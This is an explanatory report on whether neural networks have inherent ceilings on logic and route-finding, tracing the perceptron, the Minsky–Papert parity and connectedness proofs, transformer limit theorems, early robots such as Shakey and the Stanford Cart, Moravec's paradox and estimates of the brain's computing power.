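# Whether neural networks have a built-in ceiling on logic and navigation, and whether time and money are enough to reach the level of the brain

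## The claims in dispute and the terms needed to judge them

An artificial neural network is a computer program made of many simple units joined by adjustable numbers called weights. A procedure called training sets the weights from examples. Such networks run today's language models, image recognisers and self-driving cars, but people disagree about how capable they can become. Some hold that machines can do only rule-bound work, such as calculating and finding routes, while others hold that neural networks will never do that work reliably. Opponents of both views argue that the human brain is itself a physical network, so matching it should take only time and money.

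### How a network works

Take a network with a single unit and two inputs, each either 0 or 1. The unit multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results and compares the sum with a threshold:

output = 1 if w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ > t, otherwise 0

The unit computes AND when both weights are 1 and the threshold is 1.5, since its output is then 1 only when both inputs are 1. Lowering the threshold to 0.5 makes the same unit compute OR.

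Training is a way of finding such numbers. Suppose the unit starts out as OR (weights 1 and 1, threshold 0.5) and the examples call for AND. A simple rule can correct it. Whenever the output is 1 and should be 0, the rule subtracts 0.25 from the weight of each input that was 1 and adds 0.25 to the threshold. The input (0,0) gives 0, which is right. The input (1,0) gives a sum of 1, above the threshold, which is wrong, so the first weight drops to 0.75 and the threshold rises to 0.75. The input (0,1) also gives a sum of 1, which is wrong again, so the second weight drops to 0.75 and the threshold rises to 1. After these two corrections, (1,1) gives 1.5, above the threshold, and either input alone gives 0.75, below it, so all four answers are right.

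Bigger networks arrange their units in layers, and each layer takes the previous layer's outputs as its inputs. Strobl, Merrill and colleagues (2023), in *What Formal Languages Can Transformers Express?*, write the sum inside a layer as Wx + b, where x is the list of inputs, W a table of weights and b a list of "biases". A bias is a threshold with its sign reversed, so the AND unit above has a bias of −1.5. Modern networks mostly replace the abrupt jump from 0 to 1 with a gradual change, because training relies on small changes in the weights having gradual effects on the output. Training scores the network's errors with a single number, the loss, works out for every weight whether a slight increase would raise or lower the loss, and moves all the weights a small step in the direction that lowers it. It repeats these steps very many times.

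A network's parameters are its weights and biases. OpenAI's language model GPT-2 had 1.5 billion of them and its successor GPT-3 had 175 billion, according to the news site Transformer, in *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*. Today's language models use a design called the transformer, which processes all parts of its input in parallel through a fixed number of layers. One run through the layers is a forward pass. In a language model, it yields one token, a word or a piece of a word, which the program adds to the input before running the network again. When a model writes out intermediate steps this way before it answers, researchers call the steps a chain of thought.

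Compute is the amount of calculation used. Researchers measure it in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. The two-input unit needs three of these operations, plus a comparison. *Hallucination Stations* (Sikka and Sikka, 2025) calculates that Meta's Llama 3.2, a small language model with 3 billion parameters, needs about 109 billion FLOP for a 17-token prompt. Training takes far more. In July 2026, the research group Epoch AI listed xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at roughly 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

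Such a figure translates into money. Epoch AI uses this formula:

cost = FLOP ÷ (chip's peak FLOP per second × share of the peak achieved × 3,600) × price of a chip-hour

Epoch puts the peak of one chip at 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second. If we assume round figures of 40 per cent of that peak and $2 per chip-hour, a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 350 million chip-hours and costs about $700 million. On 200,000 chips it would last about ten weeks. The cost covers only that one run and excludes the experiments leading up to it.

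### Three claims

**Machines can do only rule-bound tasks.** Angus Fletcher, a professor at Ohio State University who worked in a neurophysiology lab before taking a doctorate in literature, defends this view. He told Ohio State Alumni Magazine, in *Ohio State's Angus Fletcher*, that AI is better than people at symbolic logic and will mostly help with logistics and with searching and summarising information. He thinks it will never be capable of imagination, common sense or planning with little data, because "there's a hardware limit to logic gates", the tiny switches that make up a chip.

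Fletcher gives his reasoning in *Why Computers Will Never Write Good Novels*, an essay in Nautilus. A chip's arithmetic unit runs on three operations, AND, OR and NOT. Those operations yield equations, and an equation holds in both directions, so if A equals Z, then Z equals A. A neuron passes its signal only one way, so a connection from A to Z can represent "A causes Z". Fletcher concludes that brains can think in causes and stories and that computers cannot. A single gate certainly has no grasp of cause and effect, but his argument also requires that a program running on billions of gates share that limit, which is a separate question.

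**Neural networks have a fixed ceiling on rule-bound tasks.** A ceiling is a level of performance that a given kind of system cannot pass. Sikka and Sikka derive one by counting the operations a language model performs. They put the count at about N² × d for a prompt of N tokens, each represented by d numbers, however hard the question is. Some tasks need more. The schoolbook method of multiplying two n-by-n tables of numbers takes about n³ steps, and so does the Floyd–Warshall algorithm, a standard way to find the shortest route between every pair of points on a map. They conclude that a language model will "unavoidably hallucinate", or produce false output, on such tasks. The blogger Dubach writes of transformers in *The Last Architecture Designed by Hand* that "the ceiling is proved".

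The figure N² × d covers only the work for a single token, and a model that writes a long chain of thought repeats that work for each one. Sikka and Sikka doubt that this helps, because every step still has the same bound and the token budget is too small for many tasks, but they offer this as an intuition and leave a rigorous analysis for later. They also accept that several models working together can do more than one model alone.

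A claim about a ceiling means little unless it specifies the system, the task and the resources. *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents* (Qiao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) proves a limit for a single fixed transformer of finite precision. It also proves that an agent, a system with added modules for decisions, execution and memory, can match any computer program. The claim that "neural networks cannot do arithmetic" could refer to either system.

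The ceiling claim also conflicts with the claim that machines are good only at rules, unless "machine" means a trained network in the first claim and an ordinary program in the second. An ordinary program of a dozen lines finds routes without error.

**Brain-level performance needs only time and funding.** Brain-level performance means doing the range of tasks a human brain does, about as well. This is different from performing as many operations per second as a brain. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, gave the core of the argument in a speech at the University of Toronto: "The brain is a biological computer." He asked why a digital computer could not do the same things. *OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever believes AI will shape everyone's life*, an article in The Decoder, remarks that he relied more on intuition there than on technical detail. The argument can still be broken into steps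 and each step tested.

### Two meanings of navigation, and two test problems

"Navigation" covers two different tasks. One is planning a route on a known map, where the input is a finite list of places and connections, and there is a right answer that anyone can check. The other is moving through a place that the traveller has to perceive, for example by working out from a camera image where the kerb is and whether the shape on it is a bag or a cat. The traveller has no complete list of what matters in this second task, and success is a matter of degree.

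AI systems exist both for planning routes on a map and for moving through real streets. Transformer describes a network that researchers trained to predict turn-by-turn driving directions in New York, which is map work, and Waymo's driverless cars, which have to see the street. Only map navigation is clearly rule-bound, so people who list navigation among the things machines do well must mean that kind. The route-finding in Sikka and Sikka's argument is also that kind. A system with brain-level performance would need both. The Gradient's *AGI Is Not Multimodal* argues that many problems in the physical world cannot be turned into the manipulation of symbols. If that is right, a system's ability to plan routes on a map is poor evidence that it can move through real streets.

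Throughout this report, parity is the test case for logic and reachability the test case for navigation on a map. These two small problems make the rule-bound side of the dispute precise.

Parity is the task of deciding whether a string of 0s and 1s contains an odd number of 1s. The string 1011 has three, so the answer is yes, which researchers usually write as 1. A person can solve it by reading from left to right and remembering a single bit, which starts at 0 and flips at every 1. For 1011 the bit goes 1, 1, 0, 1, and the last value is the answer. This method works for strings of any length.

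Parity is awkward for a network because it depends on every digit. Changing any one digit of 1011 flips the answer. In *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers*, Kozachinskiy, Steifer and Wałęga (2026) call parity, in a sense, the most sensitive function of its type. Deciding whether a string has more 1s than 0s is less sensitive. For 1111 the answer is yes, and it stays yes if any one digit changes. A rough impression of the string is often enough to answer this majority question, but it doesn't help with parity.

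Reachability is the task of deciding whether a path leads from one point on a map to another. Suppose there are five towns, A to E, with two-way roads A–B, B–C and D–E. A driver can get from A to C through B, but cannot get from A to E. A method that always works is to start a list with A and keep adding every town that is one road away from a town already on the list. The list grows to A, B and then to A, B, C, and stops without reaching E. A new road between C and D would connect A to E, even though it touches neither town.

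*Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* (Ye, Fu and colleagues, 2025) expresses the same method in algebra. The map becomes a table with a 1 wherever two towns share a road and a 1 for each town paired with itself. When the table is multiplied by itself, each entry counts the ways to get from one town to another in two moves, where staying put counts as a move. The entry for A and C changes from 0 to 1, while the entry for A and E stays 0 however many times the multiplication is repeated.

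*Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (2025) points out that parity can be recast as reachability, this time on a map of one-way roads. The map has two rows of points, "even so far" and "odd so far", with one column for the start and one for each digit after it. The roads into a digit's column switch rows if the digit is 1 and stay in the same row if it is 0. The string has odd parity exactly when a path leads from the "even" starting point to the last "odd" point. A method that solves reachability on every such map therefore solves parity too.

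Both problems have exact answers, can be set at any size and can be solved with a few lines of ordinary code, so nobody can blame a failure on a vague question. But they cover very little of logic and navigation, and a network that solved both perfectly might still be unable to cross a road.

### The argument from the brain, in four premises

Spelled out, the case that only time and funding are missing runs like this:

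1. The brain is a finite physical system.
2. Some neural network can represent what the brain does.
3. Training can find that network.
4. Money and time can supply the resources that the training needs.

Anyone who accepts all four must accept that enough money and time will produce brain-level performance. Refuting one of them defeats the argument but does not prove brain-level performance impossible, since there might be another way to reach it.

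Anyone who denies that the brain is a finite physical system must hold that thought involves something beyond physics or something without bound. Fletcher does not go that far, and says in Nautilus that he treats brains as machines. He disputes the next step, that a network can represent what brains do, because he believes that neurons have functions "that cannot be reduced to logic gates". He allows that some later technology, not based on electronics, might be able to represent them.

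A limit of representation would break that same step. Such a limit exists when no setting of the weights makes the network solve the task at every input size. As Kozachinskiy and colleagues note, a large enough network can compute any yes-or-no function of strings of one fixed length, but the obvious way of building it needs a network that grows exponentially with the length. There are 16 strings of four binary digits and more than 10¹⁵ strings of fifty. A limit may also appear only on large inputs. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, calculate that 32 layers are enough for a transformer to decide whether one point can be reached from another on maps of up to 128 points.

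The premise is also about *some* network, so a proof about one design doesn't apply to the others. How much such a proof matters depends on what the money is for. A proof that transformers have a ceiling would directly contradict the claim that more chips and data for today's transformers are enough. It would hardly weaken the claim if the money may also pay for research into new designs, but the claim would then be very hard to test.

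A limit of learning would break the premise that training can find the network, because suitable weights would exist but training would fail to reach them. The standard example is parity. *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* (Kövér, Butoi and colleagues, 2026) reports that transformers can represent parity yet fail to learn it in practice. The paper attributes this failure to the tiny share of possible weight settings that compute parity, which a random starting point will almost surely miss.

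Ye and colleagues found a milder case with reachability. They trained two-layer transformers on random maps of 20 points, and the networks got new maps of the same sort almost entirely right. On maps made of two separate chains of ten points, the share they got fully right fell to nearly zero, though in theory two layers should be able to handle chains of that length. The networks failed because too many of the training maps had paths too long for them, which rewarded the shortcut of guessing that two points are connected if both have many roads. When the researchers kept only maps within the networks' range, the networks learned the exact method. Better data may therefore remove a limit of learning, but it can't remove a limit of representation.

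A limit of resources would break the remaining premise, about money and time. Under such a limit, a network could learn and carry out the task, but the necessary data, compute, time or money would be unavailable. Compute has a price, as the formula above shows, but data is less simple. Transformer reports that a learner driver in Florida needs 50 supervised hours at the wheel before applying for a licence, while Waymo's system has driven more than 200 million miles on roads and billions more in simulation. Text for language models was already on the internet. For systems meant to learn how the physical world behaves, the most useful data would be first-person video of everyday chores, which is so scarce that start-ups now pay people to wear cameras on their foreheads while cooking and doing the laundry.

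## The perceptron and the first proofs of a limit, 1958 to 1988

In 1958 Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory in Buffalo, New York, announced a neural network called the perceptron. The New Yorker described it as the first serious rival to the human brain. Nobody had built one yet, but the magazine thought building one was "only a question of time (and money)". The quotation comes from *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (Olazaran, 1991), a thesis that draws on interviews with many of the people involved.

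### What the perceptron did

Rosenblatt's group finished its machine, the Mark I, towards the end of the 1950s. It had a "retina" of 400 light sensors and 512 association units, each wired at random to as many as 40 sensors. Eight response units took weighted sums of the association units' signals and gave the answer. Only these weights could change, and each had its own small motor turning a dial, so the machine filled a room. Today the association units would count as a hidden layer, meaning a layer between input and output, but training did not change the strengths of their connections to the sensors.

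The training rule was a version of the one that turned OR into AND in the previous section. In 1960 Rosenblatt proved that if any setting of the adjustable weights gives the right answers, the rule will find one after a finite number of corrections. Liu (2023), in *Reading Perceptrons*, gives a short proof. Picture the weights as an arrow, and suppose some ideal arrow of length 1 classifies every example correctly with a margin of at least γ. Each correction moves the machine's arrow at least γ further in the ideal direction, so after n corrections its length is at least nγ. But corrections happen only after mistakes, and the example added after a mistake points sideways or backwards relative to the current arrow. If no example is longer than r, the arrow's length is then at most r√n. Both can be true only while

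n ≤ (r/γ)²

What a perceptron can learn therefore depends on what its adjustable weights can represent, and how long it takes depends on the margin.

Rosenblatt (1958) calculated that a machine with 100 association units for each answer, trained on 100 squares and 100 circles, would recognise 92 per cent of the shapes it had seen and 85 per cent of new ones. The web history *Mark I Perceptron* reports that the finished Mark I did better, with 99.8 per cent on squares and circles, and a perfect score on the letters X and E after 20 training images. Commercial machines could already read print, but Nagy (2011) considered the Mark I important because it had learned to recognise its letters.

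### The promises of 1958

The US Office of Naval Research, which paid for the project, presented it to the press in Washington in July 1958. Rosenblatt had no hardware to show, so he simulated a perceptron on a $2 million IBM 704 computer. The simulation correctly classified 97 of 100 squares by whether they were on the left or right of the field. As Olazaran explains, the network grouped images by how much they overlapped on the retina. It therefore could not have told squares from triangles of about the same size if both shapes had appeared on both sides.

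The New York Times reported that the Navy expected the machine to "walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence". The newspaper also said the first perceptron would cost $100,000 and be ready in about a year (retold in Visionary Marketing, 2024). Rosenblatt later complained that the popular press had behaved like "a pack of happy bloodhounds". But according to Popular Science's *A forecast on artificial intelligence, from the 1980s and beyond*, Rosenblatt himself claimed that brains built on an assembly line could be conscious.

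Rosenblatt's own article from that summer is more careful about dates but still ambitious. He expected perceptrons to read handwriting and obey spoken commands, then to help translate speech, and "in the more distant future" to serve as automatic pilots and navigation systems. He wrote that the cost of an association unit first had to fall to a few hundredths of its current level. He expected no practical applications soon and left open whether the next stage would take "two years or ten years". The $100,000 and the one year therefore applied to a single machine, and he set no price or deadline for the rest.

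### Order, XOR and parity

Marvin Minsky of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) had known Rosenblatt since high school and argued with him at conferences. Minsky favoured symbolic AI, programs that manipulate symbols by explicit rules. In the early 1960s he and the mathematician Seymour Papert set out to establish what perceptrons could not do. They published the main theorems in *Linearly Unrecognizable Patterns* (1967) and their book *Perceptrons* in 1969.

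They were generous to the machine in one respect, since they let each hidden unit compute anything at all from the points it was connected to. They restricted only the number of points. In their notation, the perceptron answers yes to a picture X when

α₁φ₁(X) + α₂φ₂(X) + … > θ

where each φ is the output of a hidden unit, each α its weight, and θ the threshold. The order of a task is the smallest number k for which the task can be done with hidden units that each take input from at most k points.

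AND and OR have order 1. Some tasks that seem to require a view of the whole picture also have a low order. For example, a perceptron can test whether a figure is convex, meaning it has no dents or holes, with one hidden unit for every pair of points. Each unit fires when both of its points are black and the point midway between them is white, and the figure is convex if no unit fires. Each unit looks at only three points, so the order is at most 3.

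Parity cannot be computed at order 1, as the case of two inputs shows. With two inputs, parity is called exclusive or (XOR), and it is 1 when exactly one input is 1. Suppose a single unit with weights w₁ and w₂ and threshold t could compute it. The input (0,0) must give 0, so t is at least 0. The inputs (1,0) and (0,1) must give 1, so both weights are greater than t. Their sum is then greater than 2t, which is at least t, so the unit wrongly outputs 1 for (1,1). Order 2 is enough for two inputs, because a hidden unit connected to both can compute AND, and x₁ + x₂ − 2(x₁ AND x₂) equals XOR for all four input pairs.

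Minsky and Papert also proved the XOR result in a way that extends to any number of inputs. Swapping the two inputs never changes the right answer, so if two unequal weights worked, replacing both with their average would also work. The weighted sum would then depend only on how many inputs are 1, and its graph would be a straight line. To compute XOR, the line would have to be above the threshold when one input is 1 but not when neither or both are, which is impossible because a straight line cannot rise and then fall.

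For N inputs the proof has four steps:

1. Replace each hidden unit by "masks". A mask is a unit that fires when all its points are 1, and a combination of masks can reproduce any unit without using more points per mask than the unit had.
2. Reordering the inputs never changes their parity. Average the weights over all possible reorderings, and masks of the same size end up with the same weight.
3. If n inputs are 1, the number of masks of size j that fire is the number of ways to choose j things from n, which is a polynomial in n of degree j. The whole weighted sum is therefore a polynomial whose degree is at most K, the size of the largest mask.
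4. As n goes from 0 to N, the right answer changes N times, so the polynomial has to cross the threshold N times. A polynomial of degree K can do so at most K times, so K is at least N.

Parity therefore has order N, and at least one hidden unit must be connected to every input. On the Mark I, that unit would need 400 connections, ten times as many as the machine's most connected unit had.

Connecting one unit to every input doesn't make learning parity practical either. In a perceptron built from masks, the weights needed for parity at least double with each extra input. Liu calculates that such a machine with N inputs, starting from weights of zero, needs at least 2ᴺ/N corrections to learn parity, which is about 52,000 for 20 inputs and 27 billion for 40. Rosenblatt's theorem still guarantees that the machine will eventually learn it, but the margin γ is so small that the guarantee is of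 little use.

### Connectedness and the robot

The other famous theorem concerns connectedness, which is closely related to reachability. A figure made of black squares on a grid is connected if a path of black squares, each sharing an edge with the next, joins any two of its squares. Minsky and Papert proved that the order of this task grows at least as fast as the cube root of the number of squares in the grid.

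Minsky and Papert's proof uses a figure with 2m + 1 rows, each 4m² squares wide. The odd-numbered rows are solid black, and the m rows between them are white except for scattered black squares. The figure is connected exactly when each of these m rows contains at least one black square. Moving the black squares within a row doesn't affect this, so averaging again turns the weighted sum into a polynomial, this time in the m counts of black squares. Minsky and Papert then made every count depend on a single number t by setting the count in the i-th of these m rows to (t − (2i − 1))². As t runs through the whole numbers from 0 to 2m, the figure is disconnected when t is odd, because one row has no black squares, and connected when t is even. The answer therefore changes 2m times, which requires a polynomial in t of degree at least 2m. Substituting the squared expressions at most doubled the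 degree, so the order is at least m.

The grid has about 8m³ squares, which is why the bound is a cube root. The bound is low for small pictures. A grid of 8,400 squares needs an order of at least 10, and some of the Mark I's units had 40 inputs for a retina of 400 points. The theorem shows that no fixed number of inputs per unit is enough for pictures of every size, but it does not show that a machine the size of the Mark I would fail. A note added before the paper was printed raised the bound from a cube root to a square root.

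An ordinary step-by-step program can solve the same problem with very little memory. Minsky and Papert describe a procedure that the book turns into a small robot walking over the picture:

- The robot goes through the grid square by square in a fixed order until it finds black.
- It then carries on through the grid. Whenever it passes from white to black, it stores that location and walks along the edge of the black area, keeping track of where it is.
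- If it comes to a square that is earlier in the fixed order than the stored one, this edge belongs to a part it already knows, and it goes back to the stored location and carries on.
- If it gets back to the stored location without meeting an earlier square, it has found a separate piece, and the figure is disconnected.
- If it reaches the end of the grid without finding such a piece, the figure is connected.

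The robot never has to remember more than two locations, which takes about 40 bits on a grid of a million squares. Liu notes that the book also describes a robot that stores no locations and uses only a single pebble, which it can drop and pick up again.

Connectedness is thus easy for a machine that can take many steps and hard for one that must combine local evidence all at once. Parity shows the same contrast, since a machine that reads the input from left to right needs only one bit of memory to compute it. Minsky and Papert concluded that connectedness has an "inherently serial character", but they called this an intuition and hoped for a general theory of how much extra machinery it takes to save steps. Researchers have since returned to that question in theorems about transformers.

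### What the theorems left open

The theorems cover perceptrons whose hidden units each have a limited number of inputs. They do not rule out networks in which every hidden unit is connected to the whole picture, and Minsky and Papert knew that such networks can compute parity. In their 1967 paper, they discussed machines of this kind, which A. Gamba had built, with simple threshold units in the hidden layer. To compute parity, one hidden unit fires if at least one input is 1, the next if at least two are, and so on. The output unit adds their signals with weights that alternate between +1 and −1. For the string 1011, three units fire and the total is 1 − 1 + 1 = 1, so the answer is "odd". With two 1s, the total is 0. N hidden units are enough for N inputs, and with two inputs the network amounts to an OR unit minus an AND unit.

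Minsky and Papert were still "quite certain" that such machines would do badly at deeper geometric tasks. They conjectured that connectedness would require a hopelessly large number of hidden units, close to the number of closed curves that fit on the grid. They had no proof, and admitted that their symmetry method did not carry over. Their "intuitive judgment" was that networks with many layers were also sterile, and they recommended research to confirm or reject it.

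Many readers mistook the judgment for a theorem. In *One AI or Many?* (1988), Papert says that researchers were looking for one mechanism that would do everything, so they almost inevitably treated a result about some tasks as proof that networks were bad at all of them. He adds that more than half of *Perceptrons* was about things perceptrons do surprisingly well.

### Why the research declined

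The book's role in the decline that followed is disputed. In a common account, which Olazaran quotes from a 1988 text by Cruz, Rosenblatt oversold his machine, Minsky and Papert exposed its limits, and funding moved almost entirely to symbolic AI until the early 1980s. Olazaran objects that Rosenblatt and his colleagues openly discussed the limits of their machines and that both camps courted publicity. He also doubts that a proof can end a scientific controversy by itself, and attributes much of the outcome to allies, rhetoric and funding.

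Some of the decline came before the book. *Computers and Thought*, the leading early collection of AI papers, left out neural networks in 1963 because its editors found the progress there "barely discernible". Minsky told Olazaran that by 1965 people were getting worried about machines that "didn't seem to be going anywhere". Hardware was also a problem, because a machine with thousands of motor-driven weights would have been impractically large.

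Funding was also one reason for writing the book. Minsky recalled that the network researchers "were trying to get money to build bigger machines", and Papert admitted to "some hostility" and to feeling that funds were being wasted. Charles Rosen, who led a rival network project at the Stanford Research Institute, said that Minsky "knocked the hell out of our perceptron business". Rosenblatt's death in a sailing accident in 1971 held the field back further, according to IISc Connect's *The Perceptron* (2026).

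The dates make it hard to believe the book was the only cause. It probably gave funders a respectable reason for a choice many had already begun to make. But much of the testimony comes from rivals recalling events twenty years later, and it cannot show how much was due to the mathematics and how much to the competition for money.

### Backpropagation and the quarrel over size

Rosenblatt's rule compares a unit's output with the correct output, and nobody knows the correct output for a hidden unit. His group did study deeper designs, and a report that Rosenblatt (1963) edited includes a paper by Harry Kesten on four-layer perceptrons. But the field lacked a practical general method for training hidden units.

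David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularised the training method called backpropagation in 1986. Each unit's output follows a smooth S-shaped curve, whose slope at an output of y is y(1 − y). If the output unit gives 0.6 when the right answer is 1, its error signal is the shortfall times the slope, 0.4 × 0.24 = 0.096. For a hidden unit with an output of 0.8, connected to the output unit by a weight of 0.5, the error signal is 0.096 times the weight times the hidden unit's own slope, 0.096 × 0.5 × 0.16, or about 0.008. This is positive, so the hidden unit should have been slightly more active, and training raises the weights from those of its inputs that were on. The same calculation works backwards through any number of layers.

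The limits proved in 1969 did not apply to networks trained this way, because their hidden units could take input from every point. *Parallel Distributed Processing*, the 1986 book that revived the field, reports a small network that learned XOR in 2,232 training steps, an average of 558 for each of the four possible inputs.

Papert was unimpressed. A programmer could have written the function down at once, and he saw the slow learning as a sign of a general problem. The network had to learn to output yes for both (1,0) and (0,1), and each is much easier to learn alone than both together. He and Minsky had proved that the order a perceptron needs for such combinations can grow without bound. In a picture divided into regions A, B and C, deciding whether A has more black squares than C has order 1, and so does deciding whether B has more than C, but no fixed order is enough to decide whether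 both are true. The example is weaker against networks with a hidden layer than Papert's essay suggests, because the 1967 paper shows that two hidden threshold units solve it.

He also objected that the new demonstrations were so small that they "could have been done in 1970 with ease", and that nobody had a theory to show that the results would hold up on problems of realistic size. He and Minsky suspected that connectionism, as people then called neural network research, might be "built on quicksand". They expected networks to "scale very badly", like programs that search by brute force through every possibility. Liu summarises one reason the 1969 book had already given. A method that improves the weights in small steps can get stuck at a setting that no small change improves, even though a much better one exists.

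Papert was right in 1988 that the evidence came from toy problems. But his forecast was wrong for most of the tasks people have since given networks, as large language models such as GPT-3 show. It has held up better for parity, which Kövér and colleagues found transformers often fail to learn.

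## Early robots, Moravec's paradox and estimates of the brain's computing power, 1966 to today

Most of the money that left perceptron research went to symbolic AI, whose early results made logic look well suited to machines. The roboticist Hans Moravec recalls in *The Universal Robot* (1991) that by 1965 programs were proving theorems in logic and geometry, solving calculus problems and playing good checkers. Arthur Samuel's checkers program, which ran on an IBM 704, the model on which Rosenblatt had simulated his perceptron, beat a Connecticut champion. Chess took longer. Alex Bernstein wrote the first full chess program in 1958, and it "played atrociously", according to Moravec's *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998). By 1991, however, two desk-sized computers ranked among the world's hundred best players.

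### Shakey and the Stanford Cart

Early work on route-finding also succeeded. From 1966 to 1972, the Stanford Research Institute (SRI), where Charles Rosen ran his network project, worked on Shakey, the first mobile robot that could perceive its surroundings and reason about them. SRI's *Shakey the Robot* lists its abilities as planning, finding routes and rearranging simple objects.

Work on Shakey produced A*, which became a standard method of finding routes. Peter Hart, Nils Nilsson and Bertram Raphael published it in 1968. Like the method for reachability, it keeps a list of places it can get to, but it also gives each place a score:

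f = g + h

Here g is the distance travelled so far and h is an estimate of the distance still to go, such as a straight line to the goal. The program always continues from the place with the lowest score. Suppose town B is 4 km from the start and town C is 3 km, and the straight lines from them to the goal measure 5 km and 7 km. B scores 9 and C scores 10, so the program continues from B. If the road from B to the goal is also 5 km long, the goal scores 9 and the search ends without trying any road out of C. No route through C could be shorter, because no road is shorter than a straight line and so any such route must be at least 10 km long. As long as h is never more than the true remaining distance, A* finds the shortest route.

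In October 1969 Shakey's builders told it to push a box off a platform. The robot had no arm and couldn't reach the box from the floor. It found a ramp, pushed it against the platform, went up and pushed the box off, according to Cyberneticzoo's *1967 – "Shakey"*. But Shakey worked only in rooms containing plain, evenly coloured blocks.

Moravec, then a graduate student at Stanford University's AI laboratory, wanted a robot that could move through ordinary clutter. The Stanford Cart was a remote-controlled cart with a television camera, and a mainframe did all its processing. *The Stanford Cart and The CMU Rover* (Moravec, 1983) describes how it moved. At each stop, the camera slid along a 52 cm track and took nine pictures. The program picked out about 30 distinctive spots, found them in the other pictures, and used each spot's shift between pictures to calculate its distance. It then planned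 a path around the obstacles, drove the Cart about 0.75 metres along it, and started again.

Each of these moves took 10 to 15 minutes. A 20-metre course with three or four swerves took about five hours, which was also the limit of the battery. In 1979 the Cart crossed a room full of chairs in that time without human help, according to Stanford University's *Stanford Cart*. About a third of each pause went to capturing clean pictures, another third to finding and matching the spots, and the rest to updating the map, planning the route and drawing diagrams for the researcher.

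The route planning worked, but the map contained errors. The program treated obstacles as circles, turned the paths between them into a graph and searched it for the shortest route. Sometimes it used a method whose running time, like that of the Floyd–Warshall algorithm, grows with the cube of the number of points. In two indoor runs the program never detected a white cardboard tree and planned a path straight into it. Outdoors it underestimated how far the Cart had moved, so the same obstacles appeared twice on its map and seemed to block a path that was open. It also used the edges of shadows as landmarks, and it was so slow that the shadows moved by up to half a metre between stops.

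Moravec's program never failed to detect a chair, but it did worst with plain shapes, the only kind Shakey could handle. He noted the irony in his thesis, *Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation in the Real World by a Seeing Robot Rover* (1980). His method needed texture and Shakey's needed clean edges, so neither could handle everything in an ordinary room.

### Moravec's paradox

In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, Moravec wrote that it is fairly easy to give computers adult-level performance on intelligence tests or at checkers, but "difficult or impossible" to give them a one-year-old's skill at perceiving and moving. Researchers now call this Moravec's paradox.

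His explanation is evolutionary. Animals have had to see and move to survive for hundreds of millions of years, and large parts of the brain have become very efficient at it. These skills don't impress people because everyone has them. Abstract reasoning may be less than 100,000 years old, and the brain is badly organised for it, so people find it hard and assume that it is hard in itself. In *The Universal Robot*, Moravec estimated that the average computer was a million times better than a person at arithmetic, about equal in narrow areas such as chess, and a million times worse at perception and movement. In arithmetic, for example, William Shanks spent several years calculating π by hand to 707 digits, and every digit after the 527th was wrong, while in 1989 a computer calculated more than a billion digits in a few months.

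The explanation is plausible but hard to test. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan objects that the paradox describes what AI researchers choose to work on and does not predict which problems will be hard. Few researchers would write a paper about a task that is easy for both people and machines, or about one that is hopeless for both, so the tasks that remain are those that are easy for one and hard for the other.

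Part of the pattern may also come from the computers of the time. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, argues in *Intelligence without reason* that the limits of those machines shaped much of the landmark work on thought, and that researchers later mistook the results for principles. Moravec calculates that computers in general became about 100,000 times more powerful between 1960 and 1990, but the power available to a typical AI program stayed at around one million instructions per second (1 MIPS). Researchers moved from shared mainframes to cheaper machines of their own, giving up the extra speed for convenience.

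"Machines can do only logic" was therefore a fair description of hand-written programs for computers of about 1 MIPS. It doesn't describe trained networks very well, because they recognise photographs, which the Cart's program could not do, and often fail at a logical task as simple as parity.

### Dreyfus on skill and rules

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus thought faster hardware alone would not solve the problem. In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972) and later work, he argued that skill does not consist of following rules. A learner driver may change gear at a set speed because an instructor said so, but an experienced driver responds to the whole situation and often can't name any rule.

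Dreyfus objected to the idea that experts follow rules unconsciously. He argued that somebody or something has to judge whether a rule applies. If that judgement depends on another rule, a further rule is needed to determine when that one applies, and so on without end. He thought people avoid this regress because they already have a sense of what matters, which comes from having a body, needs and a shared way of life.

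Topper (2023), in *Is the Human Brain a Computer?*, sets out a related argument from Dreyfus's book. Planets go round the sun without solving a differential equation, and soap bubbles settle into the smallest possible surface without calculating it. Similarly, scientists might describe a skill with equations even if the brain computes nothing. This is a good reason to doubt that the brain works like a computer program, but it does not show that a program could never do what the brain does. Astronomers can predict where the planets will be by solving equations that the planets themselves don't solve.

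Chess also showed that a machine can match a human skill without working the way people do. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 by examining 200 million positions a second. Dreyfus may have been right about how grandmasters think, but a computer did not need to think that way to beat one.

Neural networks avoid the regress. A network that recognises cats contains no rule about whiskers. The chip running it follows rules for multiplying and adding numbers, but these apply in the same way whatever the picture shows, so the chip needs no further rule to determine when to use them.

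Dreyfus and his brother Stuart accepted in 1988 that networks were different in this respect, but they doubted that a network would generalise from its examples as people do. They thought it might need human needs and a human-like body to do so. This claim about learning is the part of Dreyfus's case that remains. The evidence supports the doubt, but not yet the proposed remedy. Carlsmith's *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain* (2020) gives examples of image networks that group pictures no person would group together and separate others that look alike to everyone. Experiments can settle whether better data would fix this or the network would need a body.

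### Is power enough?

Moravec believed that computers were too weak, and he tried to work out by how much. In a 1976 essay, *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE*, he estimated that the human visual system carries out 10,000 simple operations a second, each on an image of a million points. His laboratory's computer took 160 seconds to do one such operation, so it was about 1.6 million times too slow. He thought engineers could close a gap of about that size within ten years.

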